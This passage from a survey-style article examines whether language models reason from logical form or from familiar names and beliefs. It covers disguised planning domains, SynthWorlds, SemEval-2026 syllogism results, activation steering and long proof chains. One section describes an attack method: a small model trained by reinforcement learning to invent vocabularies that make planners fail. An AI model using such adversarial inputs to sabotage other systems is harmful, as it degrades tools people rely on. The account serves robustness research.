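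Older models show a different pattern when the domains are split the same way. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised, DeepSeek-R1 went from 50 solved tasks to 12, a loss of 76%, compared with 24% in the other four. GPT-5 lost 41% in the recognised domains and 17% in the others. These models may have known good strategies for well-known domains such as Blocksworld and Sokoban but needed the familiar names to recall them. It's also possible that these domains are harder to work through without meaningful names.

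Bohnet and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a disguise that also hides the structure. They described Blocksworld problems as operations on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. The table becomes a root node, each stack becomes a branch, and the hand becomes a node that can hold one other node at a time. Unstacking a block becomes detaching a leaf, the node at the end of a branch. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve very large problems in this form. As goals grew, failures began at about 90 blocks, earlier than in ordinary Blocksworld, and became constant after 150. In a series that increased the height of the stacks, their number and the number of goal blocks together, the largest problems it solved were graph problems, but it also made more errors on small ones. The unfamiliar description seems to have made the model less reliable without reducing the size of the largest problems it could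 solve.

However, this disguise also uses familiar words. "Root", "leaf" and "detach" are standard computing terms that describe the operations accurately. The result shows that the model didn't need the idea of stacked blocks, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the problems without meaningful words.

### What new names change besides meaning

A random string is harder for a model to copy than a word. A 16-character string usually takes many tokens, and the model has to reproduce all of them exactly each time it uses the name. A single wrong character invalidates an otherwise correct plan.

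In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time replacing a larger share of the action and relation names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B is an older model without reasoning training.

| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
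| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

With 40 problems, the margins of error are about ±15 percentage points, so the overall decline is more reliable than the change at any single step. Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole decline to the loss of readable names, because the problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same. They also report that two kinds of error caused the decline, malformed actions and actions whose preconditions were false. An action with a false precondition is a planning mistake, but a malformed action may be a copying error in a sound plan. Separate counts of the two would show how much of the decline was a failure to plan.

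Names can also be replaced without using long strings. Numbered placeholders ("term1", "term2") are short but easy to mix up, and unrelated everyday nouns ("chair", "forest") are easy to copy but have meanings that may interfere. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested both, along with random strings of five to eight characters, on tasks that required models to apply the formal rules of 35 games, such as working out the next position after a move. Three of the four models generally did well in most experiments. If a model did badly with only one type of replacement, the cause would probably be that type of name rather than the missing meaning.

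Renaming also makes models reason for longer. On average, o1-preview took 40 seconds per plain Blocksworld problem, 83 seconds with misleading words and 111 seconds with random strings. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. A model that reaches the limit may fail a task it could have solved with a higher one. The longer reasoning suggests that models can partly make up for the loss of meaningful names by reasoning more, and that the measured effect of renaming therefore depends on how much reasoning they are allowed.

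Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's successful attempts used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. They take this as evidence that the model simulates the actions one after another. Simulation would produce this pattern, but a model that only drafted its plan before answering would also write more for longer plans.

### Names chosen to make a model fail

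The invariance condition covers every possible renaming, but an experiment with random names tries only a few, so a model could do well on those and badly on others. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (November 2026) therefore searched for the worst names by training a small language model, Symbolic-Swapper, to invent vocabularies that make another model fail.

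The researchers first try many vocabularies of random words and train the small model to imitate those that caused the most failures. They then train it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward. The small model proposes several vocabularies, a program inserts each one into a planning task, and the target model attempts the task. Most of the reward is for making the plan fail, with a bonus for names that are far in meaning from the originals and a penalty for formatting mistakes. Another model sometimes reads the target's reasoning, notes where it struggled and adds advice for later rounds. The program changes only the names in the task, so a conventional planner could still solve it.

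The resulting names lowered planning success by more than 70%, even for strong reasoning models on fairly easy tasks. They were also effective against models other than the one used in training. Obadinma and Zhu report that the target models still showed some understanding of the disguised domains, but they reasoned worse and corrected fewer of their own mistakes. GPT-4's result with the dictionary was similar, since knowing what the names stood for didn't restore its ability to plan with them.

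These results measure the worst case, so they are weak evidence of how well a model handles ordinary unfamiliar names. They also don't isolate the effect of names losing their meaning, because the training rewards any name that causes failure. Obadinma and Zhu note that some names may cause failure because models are generally vulnerable to adversarial text (text designed to disrupt a model).

The early conclusion about pattern matching holds up well for the models it described. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks with meaningful names and none without them, as expected if it relied on familiar words. The conclusion doesn't hold for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 231 new tasks with no meaningful names, including 134 in domains it apparently didn't recognise. The weaker claim that names influence how well these models plan is still true. The experiments can't rule out that the newer models learned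 from disguised planning problems in training. The code that disguises problems this way has been public for years, and practice on them could teach a model to handle random names in planning but not in other tasks.

### Two sets of documents with the same facts

In a planning problem, the prompt contains every rule the model needs. Many practical tasks require a model to find information as well as reason about it, and knowledge of the real world can help with both. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) studied these two abilities by renaming the people, places and organisations in a whole collection of documents.

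They began with a connected set of facts from Wikidata, a public database. One such fact is that Ryan Reynolds was born in Vancouver. They then gave every named entity a new name of the same type and altered the dates. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, and Toronto became Metrovale. Related names changed together, so the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents from the renamed facts, and the researchers made a second set by restoring the real names. The two sets have the same sentences and links and differ only in these labels. Each contains 6,290 documents and about 161,000 facts.

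Consistent renaming matters because some questions depend on how names relate to each other. One asks who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born, and the answer is George Vancouver. In the synthetic version, Derek Veylan was born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis. If the city and its namesake had received unrelated names, the question would no longer make sense.

Gu and colleagues call the benefit of real names the knowledge advantage gap:

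KA = P_real − P_synthetic,

where each P is a model's performance on one version of the task. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,200 pairs of questions that each combine two to four facts from different documents. The score for an answer, called F1, measures how far its words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In the closed-book condition, the models saw no documents. They scored about 20 with real names and almost 0 with synthetic ones. The synthetic score has to be close to zero because no one could know where Derek Veylan was born. The gap between the two scores therefore measures how much the models remembered, not whether they reason worse with unfamiliar names.

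### Retrieval and reading comprehension

In the next condition, a search system retrieved documents once for each question before the model answered. Scores rose in both versions but more with real names, so the gap widened by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between reasoning and further searches, the gap was smaller than in the closed-book condition, by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

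The search system was part of the cause. It used GPT-5-mini to index the documents and found fewer of the relevant ones when the names were synthetic. Some answers were therefore wrong because the model was not given the right document, rather than because it made an error of inference.

In the reading comprehension condition, Gu and colleagues removed this problem by giving the models ten documents, including all those needed for the answer. The gap then disappeared, and in some cases reversed, with higher scores for synthetic names than for real ones. Gu and colleagues attribute the reversal to information a model has memorised about real people, which can interfere with its use of the documents. They emphasise in their abstract that the gap persists even when models can look things up, but that applies to tasks in which a model has to find its information. Once the models had the necessary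 documents, unfamiliar names did not measurably reduce their ability to combine the facts.

The two kinds of renaming remove different things, which may explain why models did worse with random strings in planning problems, whose prompts also contain all the necessary information. SynthWorlds changes only proper names and dates. Derek Veylan is still recognisably a person, Metronis still sounds like a city, and words such as "born" keep their meaning. The disguised planning problems also replace the words for actions and relations, which would be like replacing "born in" with "b6e9". A model may be able to treat the names of individuals as labels and still depend on the meanings of the words that connect them.

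The disagreement with *MemoReason* is harder to explain, since its models were also given the relevant passage and still did worse after the renaming. The original Wikipedia passages were probably in their training data. In SynthWorlds, a language model wrote new text for both versions, so the real-name documents had familiar facts but not familiar wording. Familiar wording may account for part of the drop in *MemoReason*, though the two studies also differ in their models and questions.

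### Navigating from page to page

In the second SynthWorlds task, a model must get from one document to another by following links, for example from Geoffrey Hinton's page to Ryan Reynolds's. The model chooses one link at a time, can go back, and has at most 30 steps. The shortest route is typically 5 links long and never more than 11.

When the models could see only the links on each page, real names raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and the two Kimi K2 models, and by about 20 for the other three. Showing them the full text of each page narrowed this gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

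The models' written reasoning suggests why. One model, navigating to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, reasoned that Ghent's page would probably link to pages about Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. With only the links visible, GPT-5-mini referred to at least one entity that no visited page had mentioned in 48% of its steps, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 60%. With the full text available, the figures fell to 35% and 15%.

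This gap differs from a failure to follow stated premises because renaming removes information that the visible pages don't replace. A model can use the name "Ghent" to infer something about pages it hasn't opened yet, which it can't do with a synthetic name. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore need to explore more in the synthetic version.

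## Premises that contradict what the model believes

To isolate the influence of belief, researchers sort problems by whether logic and belief agree. PrOntoQA's random false ontologies can't isolate that influence. The sorted problems are often syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three terms, such as birds, eagles and things that can swim.

A syllogism is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, whether or not the statements are true. Valid and invalid syllogisms can each have a believable or an unbelievable conclusion, which makes four combinations. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, which describes their entry to a competition on this subject.

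| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All cats are animals. Luna is a cat. So Luna is an animal. | All birds can swim. Eagles are birds. So eagles can swim. |
| Invalid | All dogs have fur. Some pets have fur. So some pets are dogs. | All rocks are soft. All clouds are soft. So rocks are clouds. |

The conclusion that some pets are dogs is true, but the argument for it is invalid because its premises would also be true if every furry pet were a cat. A model that ignored the premises and judged only the conclusion would get the cat and rock arguments right and the eagle and pet arguments wrong. It would score 50% on a balanced set, the same as guessing, so detecting this behavior requires a separate accuracy for each of the four cells.

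### Measuring the content effect

Suppose a model judges equal numbers of all four kinds of argument, with these accuracies:

| | Believable | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 95% | 85% |
| Invalid | 75% | 95% |

Its overall accuracy is 87.5%. It accepts 95% of the believable arguments that are valid and 25% of those that are invalid, an average of 60%. For unbelievable arguments the figures are 85% and 5%, an average of 45%. Believability therefore makes the model 15 percentage points more likely to accept an argument. If VB stands for accuracy on valid, believable arguments, IU for accuracy on invalid, unbelievable ones, and so on, this belief gap is

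[(VB − VU) + (IU − IB)] / 2.

SemEval, an annual competition for language-processing systems, made the content effect the subject of its Task 11 in 2026 and uses a different measure. Its total content effect is the average of four differences in accuracy, ignoring their signs:

(|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|) / 4.

For the model above this is (10 + 20 + 20 + 10)/4, or 15 again. The two measures don't always give the same result, because half of SemEval's differences compare valid with invalid arguments and so don't measure the effect of belief. For example, a model that gets 80% of valid arguments and 100% of invalid ones right, whether or not their conclusions are believable, has a belief gap of 0 but a total content effect of 10.

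*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) tested a system in which a language model extracts an argument's logical form and the Z3 solver checks whether it is valid. The system was right on 50.5% of valid believable arguments, 53.9% of valid unbelievable ones, 98.0% of invalid believable ones and 97.2% of invalid unbelievable ones. Its total content effect was 26.28, but its belief gap was −2.1, meaning it accepted believable arguments slightly less often than unbelievable ones. The large total came from extraction errors, which usually turn a valid argument into an invalid one but rarely do the reverse.

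### People make the same mistakes

Psychologists were already studying the content effect in people in 1983, when Evans, Barston and Pollard described the conflict between logic and belief in syllogisms. In 2022, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported human-like content effects in language models, on syllogisms and other reasoning tasks. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2024 as *Language Models, Like Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks*. Some of the biases that models show on syllogisms don't involve belief, though. Akinfaderin and Diallo cite Eisape and colleagues (2024), who found that even the largest of Google's PaLM 2 models were sensitive to the order of the terms.

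A content effect doesn't prove that a model can't reason, since people can learn logic and still make these mistakes. Judging an argument by its conclusion is also a sensible habit in everyday life. An argument with true premises and a false conclusion must be invalid, so a false conclusion is a good warning sign. The habit misleads in the eagle example only because a premise is false too.

A model that misjudges whether a conclusion follows from its premises is still wrong when people make the same mistake. A human-like error may even be worse than a random one when a person uses a model to check an argument, because the person and the model will tend to accept the same bad reasoning.

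People and language models may make similar mistakes for different reasons. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026) say the effect in people is best explained by dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast intuition from slow deliberation. They regard the mechanism in language models as an open question and investigate it in their experiments.

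### What separated the systems at SemEval

SemEval's organisers provided 960 English syllogisms for training, split almost evenly among the four cells. In one of them, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Subtask 1 asked entrants to judge the validity of 191 further English syllogisms, and the organisers ranked them by a combined score:

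accuracy / [1 + ln(1 + total content effect)].

The imaginary model above would score 87.5/(1 + ln 16), or 23.2. With the same accuracy and no content effect it would score 87.5.

At least nine of the 35 entries in the ranking got every answer right. A program can do this without a proof search, because there are only 256 kinds of syllogism. Each of the three statements takes one of four forms (all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, some S are not P), and the terms can appear in four arrangements, which gives 4³ × 4 = 256. Of these, 24 are valid if we assume existential import, the traditional rule that "all S are P" implies that some S exist.

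Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash replace the terms of each argument with letters, as in "All B are A". A program then looked up the result in a table of valid forms. The system got all 191 arguments right. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also used a lookup table and got a perfect score. These results show that a model can identify an argument's form without being misled by its content, but not that it would judge the argument correctly, since the table did that.

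Replacing terms with letters works only if the renaming is one-to-one. In a version of the task with twelve languages, one valid argument used the premise that every dog is a canine. The French text used "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", which reduced three terms to two, and the program rejected the argument. When Muhamad and colleagues had the model first put the arguments into a standard English form, accuracy rose from 96.88% to 100%.

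Other entrants used a theorem prover, a program that searches for a formal proof. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model, translate each sentence into logic separately so that the argument as a whole couldn't influence the translation. They compared several versions of the system on 500 of the training problems.

| Who does what | Accuracy | Total content effect |
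|---|---|---|
| Model translates into familiar notation, prover judges | 95.83% | 2.28 |
| Model translates into the prover's own notation, prover judges | 85.97% | 12.23 |
| Model answers directly from the English text | 84.17% | 14.67 |
| Model translates, then judges the formulas itself | 79.22% | 20.21 |

The familiar notation was LaTeX, which is common in mathematical writing. When the model wrote in the prover's notation, 18% of its formulas had syntax errors. The last row shows that translating an argument into logic doesn't by itself remove the content effect. One possible reason is that the formulas still contained meaningful names such as "computer", whereas Muhamad and colleagues used letters. Another possible reason is that small models reason less well with formulas than with sentences.

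Akinfaderin and Diallo combined the two approaches. Five classifiers, built from two Llama 4 models and Qwen3-32B with various prompts, voted on each argument, and the Z3 solver decided when the vote was three to two. Across the 960 training problems, this raised accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3% and lowered the total content effect from 3.39 to 2.85. They suggest that close votes reveal errors caused by belief, which the solver then corrects. Their figures for the four cells give this little support, since the belief gap was only 0.8 points without the solver and 0.4 with it. Most of the improvement came from reducing a general tendency to answer "valid". Accuracy on valid arguments had been 4.9 points higher than on invalid ones, and the solver cut that difference to 0.7.

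Training on enough examples also worked. Shaikh and colleagues wrote a program to generate syllogisms of all 256 kinds, some with nonsense words or symbols as terms, and trained a small network called mDeBERTa on 23,524 of them. It answered all 191 test problems correctly. They had designed training objectives to discourage reliance on belief, but the network did just as well without them. Since the training set covered every possible form, the result shows that a network can learn to classify a limited set of arguments regardless of their content, but it's weak evidence of a more general ability to reason.

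Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with placeholders in place of real things, and reached 96.34%. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, got weaker results with versions of Flan-T5 that had fewer than a billion parameters. The version with the best combined score, trained on English text alongside logical formulas, was right on 90.57% of the test problems. With formulas alone, accuracy fell to 66.49%. Abi Akl and colleagues point out that the models' earlier training had included far less formal notation than English.

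Strong and weak systems therefore differed mainly in how reliably they translated English sentences into logical form. Solvers and lookup tables make no logical errors, but their answers depend on a correct translation.

### How one error cost 42 points

A test of 191 problems has about 48 in each cell, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy in its cell by about 2.1 points. That cell appears in two of the four differences, so the total content effect becomes 1.06 and the combined score drops from 100 to 57.68. Two leaderboard entries had exactly these figures, and both ranked below an entry that made four errors but scored 95.81. That entry's total content effect was 0.02, so it must have made one error in each cell, which made the differences almost cancel out.

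Kartáč and colleagues argue that the score is too sensitive for a test of this size. Even an unbiased model, with the same true accuracy a in every cell, will make slightly more errors in some cells than in others by chance. Because the measure ignores signs, these differences never average out to zero. With N problems in each cell, the total content effect to expect from such a model is about

200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN)).

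The table applies this formula to several results on the 191 test problems.

| System | Accuracy | Total content effect | Expected by chance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with lookup table | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| mDeBERTa trained on all 256 kinds | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash answering directly | 98.43% | 2.13 | 2.0 | 45.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained with placeholders | 96.34% | 2.15 | 3.1 | 44.86 |
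| Qwen3 4B with prover | 95.29% | 3.21 | 3.5 | 39.08 |
| Flan-T5 trained on English and logic | 90.57% | 8.55 | 4.8 | 27.80 |

Only the Flan-T5 model has a total content effect well above what chance would produce. Kartáč and colleagues also simulated many unbiased models, and only four submissions to Subtask 1 had a content effect significantly larger than the simulated ones. Most of the ranking among imperfect systems therefore reflects where a few errors happened to fall. A larger test would help less than one might expect, because even with 1,000 problems, a single error would lower an otherwise perfect system's score by more than 15 points.

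Some of the errors also came from flaws in the dataset. Of the 21 mistakes that Kartáč and colleagues' prover system made on its 500 training problems, ten were due to wrong labels. For example, the organisers had marked as invalid the valid argument from "every bird is an animal" and "every animal is flightless" to "no bird is not flightless". Nine more involved ambiguous wording or arguments that didn't fit the traditional form of a syllogism, which left two clear errors. The wrong labels seem to have been removed from the test set, but the ambiguities remain.

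### Where belief enters the network

Accuracy figures can show that belief influences a model's answers, but not how. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) looked for the circuit, or set of network components, that carries out a syllogism. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. Given the premises "all cats are carnivores" and "all carnivores are mammals", a model has to complete "therefore, all cats are" with "mammals" and not "carnivores", the middle term that links the premises.

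As Akinfaderin and Diallo summarise the study, the circuit has three stages, which include suppressing the middle term and using "mover heads" to pass on the information needed for the answer. Other attention heads, which encode beliefs about the world, can interfere with this circuit. Shaikh and colleagues add that some heads were both necessary and sufficient for the inference, meaning that the model fails without them and that they can perform the inference without the rest. This supports a view between pure logic and pure recall, in which the model has a procedure that works on logical form, but its knowledge can affect the result.

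Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models represent validity and believability as directions in the space of their activations, the lists of numbers they compute while processing text, and that the two directions are closely aligned. This alignment would cause a content effect, in which a model is more likely to judge an argument valid if its conclusion is believable. Let h be the activation, v the direction for validity and p the direction for believability, both of length one. If the model judges validity by the dot product v·h, then making a conclusion more believable by an amount t changes h to h + tp and raises the validity score by t(v·p). This increase is zero when the directions are at right angles and grows as they become more closely aligned.

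The results fit this account. Models with more closely aligned directions showed larger content effects, and adding the believability direction to a model's activations changed its judgements of validity. The second finding is stronger evidence because it comes from an experimental intervention, whereas the correlation across models could have other causes.

Changing activations in this way while a model runs is called activation steering, and it can also reduce the content effect. Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced it with vectors designed to separate the two concepts. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) first located the layers where content has the most influence. They then adjusted the activations there, choosing the adjustment for each problem by comparing that problem with its nearest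 neighbours among stored examples. A fixed adjustment would push every answer the same way, which can improve answers to invalid believable arguments but worsen answers to valid ones.

Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, built steering adjustments from English syllogisms and applied them to other languages. Accuracy rose by up to 36%, with little effect on the model's general ability to predict text, and some of the benefit carried over to different kinds of task. The transfer between languages suggests that the adjustments act on something more abstract than English wording. However, accuracy can rise because steering corrects a general preference for "valid" or "invalid", as well as because it reduces the influence of belief. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which companies don't usually give outsiders.

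### Content effects in the models of 2026

Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly, had a total content effect of 2.13 on the SemEval test, almost exactly what an unbiased model would get by chance. Its accuracy also limits its belief gap. The gap is largest when every error falls where logic and belief conflict, and if the cells are equal in size, it is then twice the error rate. For Gemini 3 Flash, that is at most 3.1 points. Li and colleagues tested a strong commercial model, unnamed in their summary, that made only one error, so its gap could be at most about one point. The competition's test phase ended in early February 2026, so the best models available now are newer than these.

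Muhamad and colleagues nevertheless think belief influences Gemini 3 Flash's remaining errors. Their main example is an argument from "no bikes are cars" and "every bike is a type of vehicle" to "some vehicles are bikes". The model called it valid, but the official label is invalid. If bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, and the organisers confirmed to Kartáč and colleagues that the task assumes existential import, meaning that the things an argument names exist. Kartáč and colleagues explain the label of an argument of the same form, about birds, fish and animals, by the traditional definition of a syllogism, which requires a middle term that is absent from the conclusion. The model's answer is better evidence of a disagreement over definitions than of a content effect.

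The same team's first experiment, which compared ways of rewriting the arguments, gave a less favourable result. With the original English text, accuracy was 92.10% and the total content effect was 10.63, more than twice the 4.4 expected by chance on a test of that size. Differences in the prompt or in the choice of problems could explain the gap between this result and the later one. The content effect also varied with the prompt in other models. On a sample of 200 problems, Akinfaderin and Diallo measured a total content effect of 3.83 for Llama 4 Maverick when the prompt contained worked examples, and 10.11 when those examples also spelled out the reasoning step by step. Chance alone would produce differences of several points in a sample that small, but the result gives no reason to think that a chain of thought always keeps a model's beliefs from affecting its answers.

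Training a model to reason at length doesn't guarantee that its beliefs won't affect its answers either. Qwen3 4B, a reasoning model, had a total content effect of 14.67 when it answered directly (95% confidence interval 11.31 to 18.31), far above the 3.7 expected by chance on 500 problems. Part of that figure may come from a general preference for one answer, which can't be separated from the effect of belief using the published total.

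## Longer inference chains, wider rules and distractors

The SemEval syllogisms require a single inference from two premises. Models usually do worse when a problem needs more inferences. This may be because each added step is another chance to make a mistake, even if the model is equally accurate at every step. Or the model may have learned a procedure that works for chains about as long as those in its training but fails on longer ones.

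### What a constant error rate predicts

As with the PrOntoQA proofs, a model that gets every step right with the same probability p completes n steps with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |

A model that solved 95% of five-step problems and only 36% of twenty-step problems would fit neither row. It would have to get each of the first five steps right 99% of the time and each of the other fifteen only about 94%. A procedure learned only for short chains would produce this steeper decline, but so could other things, such as having more text to search. A steep decline therefore rules out a constant success rate per step but doesn't identify the cause.

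Guessing hides part of any decline on True-or-False questions. If a model's proofs succeed at a rate of pⁿ and it guesses whenever they fail, it scores pⁿ + (1 − pⁿ)/2 on average, so a proof rate of 36% gives a score of 68%.

In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to tasks of 5 to 50 steps. In one task, a model tracks seven variables through a series of updates. The best fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was p = 0.987, which predicts 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and the model scored 55%. The formula was less accurate on a task about rotating and rearranging a small grid. It predicts 48% at 10 steps, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25%, and about 3% at 50 steps, where it scored 10%.

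In the third task, about alliances and rivalries among ten agents, every model scored close to zero beyond five steps. Chapra and colleagues regard this as a different kind of difficulty, but a low, constant success rate per step could also explain Claude's results. At a constant rate, its 35% score at five steps would fall to about 12% at ten. It scored 5% there, but that is only two successes in 40 attempts. The study tested no reasoning models, so the scores themselves are out of date.

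Accuracy on isolated steps may not carry over to long proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often make local errors in proofs that they recognise and reject when they see the same inference on its own. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, treats a constant failure rate as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. The evidence it reviews suggests that runs either go well or fail completely, and researchers can't yet predict which.

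### Training on short proofs and testing on longer ones

Researchers can separate the two explanations by controlling which lengths a model sees in training. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, did this with the 11-billion-parameter T5 model. Each problem contained facts and rules in simple English, such as "If someone is blue then they are kind", and the model had to judge a statement and prove its answer.

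One model, called all-at-once, wrote the answer and the whole proof together. The other, called iterative, wrote one conclusion that followed from a single rule, and a program added it to the premises. These steps repeated until nothing new followed. Training covered questions up to depth 3, and the test went up to depth 5. In the version shown here, any statement without a proof counts as false.

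| Depth | Answers, all at once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all at once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 98.2% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 99.7% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 98.9% | 27.4% | 87.8% |

At depth 3, the all-at-once model got 93.4% of proofs right, or about 97.8% per step. At that per-step rate, it would get 89% right at depth 5, but it got only 27.4%. When Tafjord and colleagues included depth-5 questions in training, the same method reached 89.3%. T5 could therefore learn to write five-step proofs, but training on shorter proofs wasn't enough.

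The iterative model avoided most of this loss because it made only one inference at a time. Its errors still accumulated, but slowly. The result shows that the network had learned a reusable step, which the program around it repeated. Some theories in the depth-3 set had implications up to seven steps deep. The iterative model trained on every implication of a theory, so it may have seen the later steps of some long chains.

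In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) trained much smaller networks, with 2.5 to 3.5 million parameters, on stories about families. The networks had to work out, for example, how Florence is related to Betty from facts about other relatives. A story with k facts needs k − 1 inference steps. The researchers trained the networks on stories with two, four or six facts and tested them on every number from two to ten. On simply worded stories, most networks could handle three and five facts, but all had difficulty with seven or more.

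Gontier and colleagues also varied the order of the proof. A forward-chaining proof starts from the given facts and ends with the answer, while a backward-chaining proof starts with the step that contains the answer and then justifies it. Forward chaining led to more valid proofs, but backward chaining generally led to more accurate answers. The researchers attribute this to networks of this kind depending heavily on position, since the answer is always in the first step of a backward proof, while its position in a forward proof changes with the proof's length. The drawback of backward chaining is that the network has to produce the answer before writing any of the reasoning.

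Networks that answered without writing a proof often did best on the simply worded stories. One reason may be that the proofs the other networks wrote for unfamiliar lengths were mostly invalid. When Gontier and colleagues supplied a correct proof, the network only had to copy the answer from it, but accuracy still fell on longer problems. At least some of the failure therefore came from difficulty with long text, not inference.

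### Chains shorter than those in training

A model that has learned a general procedure should also handle chains shorter than those it was trained on. Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, call success on longer chains recursive generalisation and success on shorter ones compositional generalisation. They trained Google's FLAN-T5-base and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on sets of about 40 syllogism-style premises with invented words as terms. One task was to select exactly the premises needed for a conclusion, and the other was to find a statement that would complete a proof by contradiction.

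For each type of argument, the researchers removed either the five shortest or the five longest chain lengths from training, then tested the models on the missing lengths. The table compares these models with models trained on every length.

| Test chains | Seen in training | Selecting premises, T5 | Selecting premises, GPT | Contradiction, T5 | Contradiction, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Yes | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
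| Shortest | No | 84% | 76% | 67% | 85% |
| Longest | Yes | 79% | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Longest | No | 80% | 82% | 71% | 86% |

The longest chains were harder, but having seen such lengths in training made little difference. Unlike the all-at-once result in *ProofWriter*, this is more consistent with errors accumulating than with a procedure that stops working at unfamiliar lengths. The newer models may have handled extra length better because they had to produce a list of premises, which is easier to extend than the nested proof required in *ProofWriter*.

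Removing the short chains hurt performance much more. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the models can extend a pattern without understanding its parts. Their clearest example is an argument of the form "all a are b, all c are d, some a are not d, so some b are not c". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at selecting premises fell from 91% to 20% on the shortest versions of this argument.

However, some of the answers counted as errors included unnecessary premises but still allowed a valid proof. Accepting them raises GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 26 points at the shortest length and by 9 points over all the missing short lengths. The model had partly learned how long an answer should be, which explains a good share of its apparent failure. The models also made worse errors, sometimes confusing two types of argument and inventing premises to complete the wrong one.

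### When writing a proof lowers accuracy

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Boule or Baguette?* that modern open models, like the small networks, did best without a proof, but only on some kinds of problem. Their dataset, PITA, has over 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple statements with "and", "or" and "implies". A model has to decide whether a statement is always true, no matter which of its parts are true or false. Some models learned to write a formal proof before answering, and others learned to answer immediately. Training covered proofs up to the median length, and the test used longer ones.

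Depth here means the number of distinct states that a proof search passes through, including dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size. The title compares broad, shallow sets of problems to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on the pigeonhole problems and the 32-billion-parameter version on the rest.

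| Problems | Shape | Immediate answer | Proof first | Proofs that reached no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| "Implies" only | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Whether a list contains p | Narrow, deep | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole | Narrow, deepest | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

The pigeonhole principle is that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. The problems limit which holes each pigeon may use, and their proofs can be extremely long.

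Tong and colleagues offer two reasons for the reversal, one of which is that models often don't finish long proofs. On the pigeonhole problems, almost half the outputs reached the length limit without an answer and counted as wrong.

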